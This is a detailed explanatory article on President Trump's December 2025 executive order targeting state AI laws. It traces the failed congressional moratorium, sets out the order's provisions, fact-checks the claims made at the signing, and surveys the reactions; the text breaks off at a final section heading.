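# Trump's December 2025 signing of the executive order against state AI laws

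## May to December 2025: the failed moratorium and the text of the order

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in court and to use federal grant money to pressure states that keep such laws. Republican leaders had tried twice earlier that year to get Congress to block state AI laws. Both attempts failed, and the order is limited to steps the administration could take without Congress.

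All of these efforts aimed at preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law where the two conflict or where Congress has reserved the subject for federal law. Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing a statute. A federal agency can sometimes do so by regulation, but in general only if Congress has given it the authority. Bullock (2025) explained in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, that an executive order can announce policy and instruct officials, but it is not a law and generally cannot override a state statute. The signing therefore did not change the laws of Colorado or California. Changing them would require a court to strike them down, a state to give way under financial pressure, or an agency or Congress to make new federal law.

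### Why states were writing AI laws

States legislated largely because Congress did not. They had passed hundreds of AI-related laws in recent years, on matters from child safety to algorithmic bias, while Congress stayed mostly dormant, as Lima-Strong (2025), in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*, described. For 2025 alone the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning House Democrats, counted AI bills in all 50 states and around 100 measures adopted or enacted in 38 of them. Three state measures came up again and again in Washington:

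- The Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), from 2024, targets algorithmic discrimination: automated decisions that produce unlawful differences in treatment or impact between protected groups.
- California's SB 53, from 2025, makes developers of advanced AI models disclose how they plan to mitigate risks, as SiliconANGLE's *Trump could sign executive order to preempt state AI laws* (2025) noted.
- New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, is also a transparency law for AI developers; the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced its model to an earlier California safety bill that the governor there had vetoed.

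Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's AI act but later supported broad federal preemption as a way to get rid of it, according to Bullock.

### The moratorium in the budget bill

The House of Representatives first passed the moratorium, a proposal to bar states from enforcing AI laws for a period of years, on 22 May 2025 as one section of a very large budget bill. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that the bill passed 215 to 214 and that most of the public argument was about taxes and spending.

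Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* would have barred state and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The ban reached well beyond chatbots because "automated decision system" covered any statistical or data-analytic process whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision. Provisions with criminal penalties would have stayed enforceable. So would laws whose main purpose and effect was to ease the use of AI, provided that they imposed no substantive requirement on AI that did not also apply to comparable systems, and charged only reasonable, cost-based fees. The bill joined these conditions with "and", so, read literally, it required a law to meet all of them. Representative Jay Obernolte,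 a California Republican who backed the moratorium, read it more generously, saying that states could still use their consumer-protection laws against fraud and deception as long as those laws did not single out AI.

Supporters wanted one set of rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told senators in May that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". A vice-president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately. But Europe had its own law to replace national ones, and the House bill included no such law. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had raised this objection before the bill reached the Senate, saying that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it passed a preemptive federal law.

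Senate Republicans had to change the ban because they were moving the bill through budget reconciliation. That procedure avoids the usual 60-vote hurdle, but the Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about non-budgetary policy out of such bills. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* described how Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the prohibition into a condition on funding. He attached it to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet connections. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported that Cruz's text of 5 June added $500 million to the programme for AI infrastructure and limited eligibility to states that paused their AI rules. By late June the provision had a softer name,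 a "temporary pause", according to Axios (2025), and the Senate parliamentarian had cleared it.

The amount of money a state could lose remained in dispute to the end. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported on 30 June that Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the wording could tie up all $42.45 billion, and that Cruz denied it. Bullock later wrote that under the final drafts a state risked its existing BEAD money only if it chose to accept a share of the new $500 million, which helps to explain why the two continued to disagree.

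On 29 June Cruz and Blackburn announced a compromise that cut the pause to five years and listed exemptions for laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The last exemption mattered to Blackburn because Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. But to qualify, a law also had to avoid placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out that evening in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act's burden falls almost entirely on AI companies, so the exemption would probably fail to protect the law it was written for. A coalition of more than 130 organisations raised a similar complaint, included in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a compilation from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee.

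Blackburn abandoned the deal a day after announcing it. On the night of 30 June she joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to strike the whole provision, and shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* and the Associated Press report *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) both give this count. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the provision. Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had failed to legislate on deepfakes and online privacy: "But you know who has passed it? It is our states."

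Support for the moratorium collapsed at the last moment, so the 99 to 1 vote to strike it overstates how many senators opposed preemption in principle. Cruz voted to strike his own provision after the compromise failed, and he insisted that the deal would have "passed easily" had Blackburn stayed with it. Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, also said that it had looked likely to survive only hours before the vote.

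Lobbying over the moratorium crossed party lines. Microsoft and Meta treated it as a top priority, and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The national associations of manufacturers and retailers also backed it. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organisations such as the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress opposed it. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother suing a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's death, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let AI companies market dangerous products without accountability.

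### The defence bill and the leaked draft

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise reopened the matter on 17 November, when he said Republicans were looking at putting preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump endorsed the idea the next day, writing on his platform Truth Social, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*, 2025).

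The terms of this second attempt cannot be compared with those of the first because its sponsors never published a text. Neither chamber's version of the defence bill had contained preemption, as MacKenzie complained in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* on behalf of an advocacy group opposed to it. According to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2025), some of the proposals in circulation would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. The measure would have needed Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate, whatever its wording, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "a poison pill".

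Sacks led the push. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state laws. The industry was also preparing for the 2026 elections through Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund. Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025) named Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, as one of the fund's targets. Bores said that if Congress was not solving the problem, "obviously the states should step up". Transformer's opinion piece *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* described a coalition against preemption that ran from the Trump ally Steve Bannon to Senator Bernie Sanders. Members of the defence committees also resisted. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure,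 and lawmakers left it out of the text they released five days later.

A fallback had already leaked on 19 November: a six-page draft executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI ...". Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reported that Sacks would be involved in most of the agency work the draft called for, and judged that the order would have far less force than legislation. Press reports said Trump would sign it within two days. Instead, the White House apparently put it on hold while Congress tried again, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

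Trump revived it on Monday 8 December, the morning after the defence bill appeared without preemption. "There must be only One Rulebook," he wrote, promising a "ONE RULE" order that week and saying that a company could not be expected to seek 50 approvals. StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025) reported the post alongside objections, including Florida Governor Ron DeSantis's earlier description of preemption as "a subsidy to Big Tech". An executive order cannot create the single rulebook for AI companies that Trump promised, and the one he signed three days later only gives instructions to federal officials.

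### What the signed order requires

The table lists the tasks in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Deadlines run from the signing on 11 December 2025 unless otherwise noted.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Establish the AI Litigation Task Force | 30 days (10 January 2026) |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation that identifies onerous state AI laws | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
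| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice on conditions for remaining BEAD money | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Assess whether they can attach conditions to discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on truthful outputs | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
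| 8 | The president's AI and science advisers | Draft a recommendation to Congress | None |

Section 1 of the order argues that 50 regulatory regimes burden companies, especially start-ups, that some states force "ideological bias" into AI models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. The only state law it singles out is Colorado's. The leaked draft was harsher. It also attacked California's SB 53 and blamed state AI laws on advocates of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", a phrase that Transformer highlighted when it published the document in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. The signed version drops both passages and adds a promise to work with Congress on a national framework that protects children, copyright and communities. Section 2 makes it US policy to sustain the country's lead in AI through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Later sections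 measure state laws against this policy.

Section 3 creates the AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department unit whose sole responsibility is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful on any other ground the Attorney General finds. The draft directed the unit to challenge "State AI laws" in general. The final order limits it to laws inconsistent with the policy, but the policy's "minimally burdensome" standard is so loose that this limit excludes few regulations. The task force may challenge laws on the Commerce list, but it can sue without waiting for the list.

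Section 4 requires Commerce to compile that list by identifying "onerous" laws that conflict with the policy, and to say which laws it refers to the task force. The order does not define "onerous" further, but the list must at least include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The signed text also allows Commerce to name state laws that promote innovation, which the draft, as transcribed in *Rumored Trump EO* on the forum LessWrong, did not mention.

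Section 5(a) uses federal broadband money to discourage state AI laws, as Cruz had tried to do in June. States whose laws Commerce lists as onerous become ineligible for BEAD non-deployment funds, the money left over once a state has paid for its networks. Broadband Breakfast put these funds at $21 billion across all states and territories. Cruz's final text applied only to states that opted into new money, while the order applies to any state with a listed law, and does so without a statute behind it. *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet from the day of the signing, describes this as an instruction to withhold funds and omits the order's qualifier, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". How much the law allows was contested from the start.

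The condition also depends on Commerce's list of state laws. It applies to laws "identified pursuant to section 4", so no state is ineligible until Commerce publishes that list, even if it issues the BEAD notice on time.

Section 5(b) is looser and could affect more money. Under it, every agency is to determine whether it may reserve discretionary grants for states that have no conflicting AI law, or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while the grant runs. The listed laws are only examples, so an agency could act on a law that Commerce never named. Bullock estimated that Washington gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year in grants, more than a quarter of it discretionary. The draft had required agencies to take "immediate steps", but the signed order has them consult Sacks's office and sets no deadline.

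Section 6 requires the FCC, which regulates communications, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Bullock took the targets to be SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The FCC must open the proceeding within 90 days of Commerce publishing its list. If Commerce had published on the last day allowed, the FCC's deadline would have been 9 June 2026. If Commerce never publishes the list, the FCC has no deadline.

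Section 7 contains the order's most unusual legal argument. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC enforces that ban. According to the order, a state that makes a developer change a model's otherwise truthful answers, for instance to even out results between demographic groups, is requiring deception, so the federal ban overrides the state's rule. The FTC must issue a policy statement explaining when this happens. The argument assumes that the unaltered output was true, which is the point in dispute when someone alleges that an algorithm is biased. The policy statement would not preempt any state law by itself, but companies could cite it in court.

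The largest change from draft to signed order is in section 8. Both versions call for a legislative recommendation for a federal AI law that would preempt conflicting state laws. The signed version adds that the recommendation must not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data-centre infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. It also allows the administration to add "other topics" to this list later.

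These exemptions bind only the two advisers who draft the recommendation. Sections 3 to 7 contain no equivalent, so nothing in the order prevents the task force from suing over a state's child-safety law for chatbots, or Commerce from listing that law as onerous and putting the state's broadband money at risk.

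## 11 December 2025: what was said in the Oval Office

Trump signed the order on a Thursday evening. He began speaking at 6:05 p.m., according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025). Rev's full transcript, *AI Executive Order*, covers about 27 minutes. The first eleven were mostly about AI, with a digression on car plants and tariffs. AI came up again for about a minute when a reporter asked about China. Most of the rest was about Venezuela, a redistricting vote in Indiana, Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

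Four people besides Trump spoke about the order: Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary; David Sacks, the president's AI and crypto adviser; Senator Ted Cruz; and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department must compile the list of onerous state laws, stood between Cruz and Sacks in the photograph accompanying *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) also placed the technology investor Chamath Palihapitiya at Trump's side. The record of the signing does not list Palihapitiya, but it does list Sriram Krishnan, the White House senior policy adviser on AI. The transcript attributes no remarks to Lutnick, Krishnan or Palihapitiya. Trump said that Tim Cook, the head of Apple, had "just left".

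### The remarks on AI

Trump opened by saying he had always thought the technology should be called "SI, Supreme Intelligence", but that somebody had settled on "artificial" and that was fine with him.

Trump justified the order by saying that companies were spending trillions of dollars and needed "one central source of approval". He said no company could cope with "50 different approvals from 50 different states", because a single hostile state could stop it. His example was Illinois under Governor JB Pritzker, whom he called "a totally unreasonable person". He expected the AI race to have only one winner, the United States or China, and said the United States was ahead "by a lot". He first said China had a central source of approval, then immediately doubted that it had any approval process: "They just go and build." A few minutes later he said, "China is unified, because they have one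 vote, that's President Xi."

Trump also claimed "great Republican support" and thought he probably had Democratic support too. He said he had talked to Republican senators who had questions and that he seemed to have won them over. In July, however, all but one Republican senator had voted to strike the moratorium.

Scharf described the order as a step towards "a single national framework" and named Sacks as one of its "key authors".

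Sacks then told Trump that more than 1,000 bills to regulate AI were "going through state legislatures right now", over 100 had already passed, and a quarter of them were in California, New York and Illinois. He called this "50 states running in 50 different directions". He said the administration would work with Congress on a federal standard and meanwhile push back on the most onerous state rules, but not on all of them: "kid safety, we're going to protect."

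Cruz said that Bill Clinton faced a similar moment at the start of the internet in the 1990s and "signed an executive order, just like you're doing", which set a light-touch approach to regulation, while the European Union regulated heavily. He said the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50% larger, which he attributed to technology and shale gas and oil. He also argued that the country that wins the AI race will shape AI with its values, and contrasted American free speech and individual liberty with Chinese surveillance and central control.

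Bessent called the contest with China "pass/fail". He described AI as the latest in a series of American build-outs, from canals and railways to the internet, and said that defence spending would be wasted if Chinese AI could get around a system such as Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. He also predicted that communities near AI data centres would pay the same for electricity as other places, or less, because Trump was letting the companies build their own power supply.

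The first reporter asked whether Trump worried more about losing the race to China or about AI's potential threat to humanity. "Both," he answered. "We're looking at that very strongly." He then talked about AI's contribution to cancer research and about construction that would stop without the order, and finished by saying that failing to act would be "the greatest gift to China" that the country had ever received. He did not describe any threat to humanity or any measure against one. The order calls for a national framework under which "communities are safeguarded", but it gives no agency the job of studying or reducing dangers from advanced AI.

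Another reporter asked what agreements Trump might reach with China on the national security risks of AI, and mentioned a "vague agreement" from the Biden years about AI and nuclear weapons. Trump said he spoke to Xi Jinping about AI "a lot", then turned to rare earths and Chinese purchases of soybeans. Pressed for specifics, he said he had raised "denuclearization" with both China and Russia, and made clear he meant nuclear weapons themselves. He did not say what he or Xi had proposed on AI.

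### Did states require approvals?

Trump's central claim was wrong about AI models. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by the policy-tracking firm MultiState, counts 136 AI-related laws that states enacted in 2025 up to 21 November, and summarises the 26 that impose duties on private companies that develop AI or use it in their business. None of the 26 summaries mentions developers needing a state's permission to build or release a model. Most of these laws ban a particular use or require a notice or safety procedure. Maine, for example, requires businesses to disclose clearly that a chatbot is not human when customers might otherwise be misled. Nevada bars utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut service in an emergency. An Illinois law comes closest to requiring a permit, since it reserves therapy for licensed professionals, including therapy offered through AI on the internet.

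The state laws that most concern the leading AI companies rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced systems. The report must summarise the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments. The developer must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, as Brookings explained. A company that skips the report breaks the law, but it doesn't need an official to accept the report before releasing the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this "a very light-touch approach". The committee is part of the legislature that passed the law, but its description fits the duties the law imposes.

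New York's governor had not yet decided on the RAISE Act when Trump signed the order. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, described the act as forbidding developers to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would restrict releases more than SB 53 does, but it would not require companies to get a permit. Even the stricter bill that Illinois legislators sent to Pritzker in 2026 would only add an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own safety policies, according to Fortune (2026).

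The White House fact sheet issued the same day was more accurate than the president. In it, the White House complained of "rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements" and did not mention approvals. The order also does not create the central source of approval that Trump promised. The closest equivalent came in June 2026, when a separate order set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models before release, according to Fortune (2026).

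Trump may have been thinking of buildings, since he spoke of companies putting up power plants and of his administration "getting them rapid approvals". Data centres do need state and local permits, but a company building in Texas does not need them from 50 states. The order also does little about such permits, because it largely leaves data-centre infrastructure to the states.

### How many bills, and how many laws

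Sacks's two headline numbers were about right. An official of the National Conference of State Legislatures, quoted by PYMNTS, gave nearly the same figures, roughly 1,000 bills in 2025 and about 100 laws. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) also counted more than 1,000 bills and roughly 100 laws, in 38 states.

Other counts differ because researchers disagree about what makes a bill an AI bill. MultiState includes autonomous vehicles, facial recognition, study committees and budget items. Its *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* put the year-end total at 1,208 bills and 144 laws. The firm later raised the number of laws to 145, a figure cited in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026). *Debunking The Deregulators*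 (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for a consumer advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, used a Vanderbilt University database that includes still more. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, counted only bills that could directly or indirectly affect private companies, which excluded most criminal statutes, election rules and state training schemes.

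| Source | Date of count | Bills in 2025 | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks, at the signing | 11 December 2025 | over 1,000 | over 100 |
| Winters and Weiland | August 2025 | 1,065 | 219 |
| Gluck and colleagues | October 2025 | 210 | about 9% |
| MultiState | 21 November 2025 | 1,136 | 136 |
| MultiState | End of 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |

Sacks called them bills "to regulate AI", but most of them would not have regulated AI companies. Of the 136 laws that MultiState had found by late November, 110 placed no mandate on private developers or deployers. Of those, 65 dealt with deepfakes, mostly by punishing the people who make or spread them, 19 governed the public sector's own use of AI, and 26 contained no mandate for anyone. The year-end update was similar, with 28 of 144 laws imposing duties on the private sector.

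The bills that failed were similarly mixed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the figure in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* while Congress was debating the moratorium. He estimated that about 40% of the bills were not really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest placed no specific requirements on developers. He would have been surprised if more than 40 proposals a year mattered to companies building the most advanced models.

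Many of the roughly 1,000 bills that Sacks cited as evidence of the problem fall under subjects that the administration said it would leave to the states. The University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026) sorted the bills by theme, using preliminary data from the same state legislatures' conference. It counted 223 on governments' own use of AI and 72 on child safety, or 295 in total. Sacks promised to protect laws on children, and the order bars him from proposing to preempt state laws on either subject.

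"Right now" was also misleading, because most of the thousand bills were not moving through a legislature in December. Only seven state legislatures were still in session by 21 November, according to MultiState. Some bills could return in 2026 in states with two-year sessions.

The accuracy of Sacks's claim that a quarter of "them" came from California, New York and Illinois depends on whether he was counting bills or laws. The share is plausible for bills, since Winters and Weiland placed all three states among the five most active. It is less plausible for laws, because in their August data 62% of new laws came from states that Trump won in 2024. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa found that, in the five most common subject areas, New York considered 76 bills and enacted few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. However, California signed many of its laws after the August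 count. Of the 26 laws on MultiState's November list that impose duties on companies, 11 (42%) came from the three states: eight from California, two from New York and one from Illinois. Sacks therefore understated the three states' share of the laws that matter most to the industry.

This concentration supports his complaint that a few Democratic states set rules for the whole industry, but it weakens his complaint about 50 states going 50 ways. Hayden examined 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found rules for developers or deployers in only 33 of them, spread over 12 states. Hayden read the laws as an emerging consensus on disclosure, safety and accountability. Laws with similar aims can still require different paperwork, and Gluck and colleagues, who do not side with the moratorium's backers, listed inconsistent definitions as a persistent problem. A company that runs a mental-health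 chatbot nationwide must work out what Illinois, Nevada, Utah and California each require. Sacks cited a thousand bills, but his case would have been harder to rebut if he had based it on the differing requirements of a couple of dozen laws.

The leaked draft of the order cited more than 1,000 bills that threatened innovation, but the White House dropped the figure from the signed version. Hendrix, who called the claim disputed, noted that Sacks still repeated it at the ceremony. The claim also appears in the fact sheet.

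### Clinton's internet policy and the size of the economy

Cruz's precedent was real, but it didn't work the way he described. In July 1997 Clinton published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a policy paper recommending that governments avoid undue restrictions on online business, and issued a memorandum directing federal agencies to follow it. Neither was a formal executive order, and neither overrode state law. Congress did that through two statutes, both of which Clinton signed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, from 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post and displaces inconsistent state laws. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 temporarily stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access. Cruz's comparison is fair in that Clinton's memorandum and Trump's order both instruct federal officials, but Trump had failed to get Congress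 to pass similar limits on state AI laws.

The economic comparison depends on the measure. At market exchange rates Cruz was roughly right. The United States produced about $29 trillion in 2024 and the European Union about $19 trillion, up from similar levels in 1993. But a dollar buys more in much of Europe than in America, and adjusting for prices removes most of the gap. The American population has also grown much faster, and Britain's departure from the EU reduced the European total. A comparison of national output in dollars therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from regulation, and Cruz himself gave part of the credit to shale. These adjustments do not show that Europe has kept pace in technology.

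Trump gave the least plausible figure of the evening when he said that AI, at least for a time, "could be 50%, 60% of our economy going forward". The American economy produces around $30 trillion a year, so half of it would be $15 trillion a year. The "trillions of dollars" of construction he mentioned in the same answer would fall far short of that even if companies spent it all within a year or two. He may have meant a share of economic growth, though he did not say so. A new industry can supply half of a year's growth while remaining a small part of the whole economy.

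### The promise on child safety

Sacks's assurance about children was broader than the order Trump was about to sign, which exempts child safety only in its recommendation to Congress. Press coverage tended to omit this limit. Bedayn (2025) wrote in the Associated Press explainer *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states* that the order did not seek to preempt state child-safety protections, and S&P Global Market Intelligence later wrote that it "carves out child safety from preemption".

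Sacks also did not say what counts as a child-safety law. The definition could matter for California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots that simulate a friend or partner. Companies that run these chatbots must remind minors every three hours to take a break and try to keep sexual content away from them. The law also requires safeguards against suicide and self-harm for users of any age, and a notice to anyone who might mistake the chatbot for a person. An official could honour the promise by sparing the whole law or only its rules for minors.

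The promise had some practical value because the Justice and Commerce Departments must consult Sacks's office about which laws to pursue, and he could advise them to leave laws protecting children alone. But a state could not enforce his words in court, and the order's closing section says that the order itself creates no rights enforceable against the federal government.

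## December 2025: reactions and legal objections

Business groups welcomed the order, mostly as a stopgap. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025), published on the day of the signing, Jordan Crenshaw commended Trump for tackling a "patchwork" of state laws and asked Congress for a permanent national policy. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) quoted Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote that Trump had given companies room to innovate "while Congress finishes the job". NetChoice, a trade association for internet platforms, also applauded the order, according to MLex's *NetChoice applauds Trump defending US against 'AI red tape patchwork'* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level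 AI Regulation* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Google had lobbied for months for such a step.

### Start-ups, state borders and China

Supporters argued that differing state laws hurt start-ups most. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, had made this case in September for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in such companies. A large company can hand audits, impact assessments and safety protocols to hundreds of lawyers, while a start-up may not employ one. They cited a study of Europe's privacy law in which profits fell 12% at small companies and less than 5% at large ones. They also thought compulsory assessments of catastrophic harm could make products less safe, because a small developer would have less time to fix everyday faults.

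This argument fits some state laws better than others. Colorado's act covers businesses that use AI for decisions on hiring, education or banking, so it applies to many ordinary companies. California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly every start-up.

Supporters also objected that one state's law can govern companies everywhere. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* of a "Sacramento effect", in which California sets national rules because Congress has set none. Perault and Ramaswamy cited New York's RAISE Act, which applies to models deployed in the state. A Seattle developer could be liable in New York because another company had built a service there on its model, even if the developer had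 forbidden that use. Developers of open-source models are most exposed, since anyone can download their work.

R Street and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both linked state regulation to competition with China, though R Street did not estimate how much state laws had slowed any American developer. The administration's own chip policy weakened this argument. Trump had recently allowed Nvidia to sell its second-most advanced AI chips to China, and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute warned in Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025) that large sales could dilute "our most significant advantage in the AI race". On 15 December, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said in Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI Bill of Rights will move forward* (2025) that China was not competing to produce "slop and things that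 are going to harm children", so Florida could restrict them without helping China.

The following week, Andreessen Horowitz set out the federal law it wanted in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. Congress would regulate how companies develop models, and states would police harmful uses such as fraud and discrimination. Developers of powerful models would disclose basic facts, including who built the model, when it came out, what it is for and which languages it supports. The list has no equivalent of the catastrophic-risk summaries that SB 53 requires, although the firm suggested that a federal office could test models for dangerous capabilities.

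### Opponents in both parties

Democrats attacked the order as a favour to donors. Governor Gavin Newsom of California said on 11 December that Trump and Sacks were "running a con", and his office's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* listed state laws he considered at risk, including those on child safety, sexual deepfakes and catastrophic harms. On 16 December, Senator Michael Bennet's office called the order a "dangerous overreach of power" in *Bennet Statement on President Trump’s Executive Order Blocking State-Level AI Laws* (2025). Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, said in its *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies’ Christmas Wish* that large technology companies had spent at least $1.1 billion on campaign contributions and lobbying during and since the last election cycle, and that there was "zero evidence" that state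 rules impeded innovation.

Civil liberties groups focused on the president's authority. The ACLU (2025) called the order a "unilateral attack" on state regulation. John Davisson, litigation director at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), said the order did not identify any legal authority that would let the executive preempt state laws (EPIC, *Trump signs executive order on ‘national framework’ for AI regulation*, 2025).

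Several Republicans defended the states. DeSantis wrote on 8 December, hours after Trump announced the order, that the order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", according to Route Fifty's *‘AI Week’ crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025). Governor Spencer Cox of Utah said on 11 December that he preferred an alternative order that did not bar state laws. Conservative populists had pitched two such drafts to the White House that week, Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* reported. Former Trump adviser Steve Bannon told Axios on the day of the signing that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and now "completely misleads the President on preemption".

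DeSantis also played down the conflict. By 15 December he was arguing that Florida's proposals, including limits on deepfakes and protections for children, were "very consistent" with the order, according to Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order*.

State officials differed on when to sue. According to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025), Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, wrote to congressional leaders before the signing that he would sue if the administration adopted the draft order, although he thought his state's AI act had "much room for improvement". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said on 12 December that his office would not sue until there was "action" to challenge. State Senator Josh Becker, a co-author of California's companion-chatbot law, asked whether the order affected it.

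Groups concerned with catastrophic risk worried most about the order's effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The leaked draft had dismissed such risk as a "purely speculative suspicion", but the White House removed the phrase. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, saw the change as a small win for these groups and now considered it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the administration would target SB 53. Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit that works on child safety and threats from AI, told NPR that the order was meant to create "massive legal uncertainty" for companies to exploit.

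Polling gave opponents some support but did not clearly measure national opinion. On 8 December, Demand Progress, an advocacy group opposed to preemption, reported on its own poll in *AI Executive Order a Giveaway to David Sacks & Big Tech* (2025). It said large majorities of Democratic and independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to fight the attempt by Trump, Cruz and Scalise to ban state AI laws. This result leaves out Republican voters and concerns party strategy as much as preemption. Answers also depend on how pollsters describe the policy. Bullock observed that a federal AI policy is considerably more popular than a ban on state AI policies.

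### What the president can do alone

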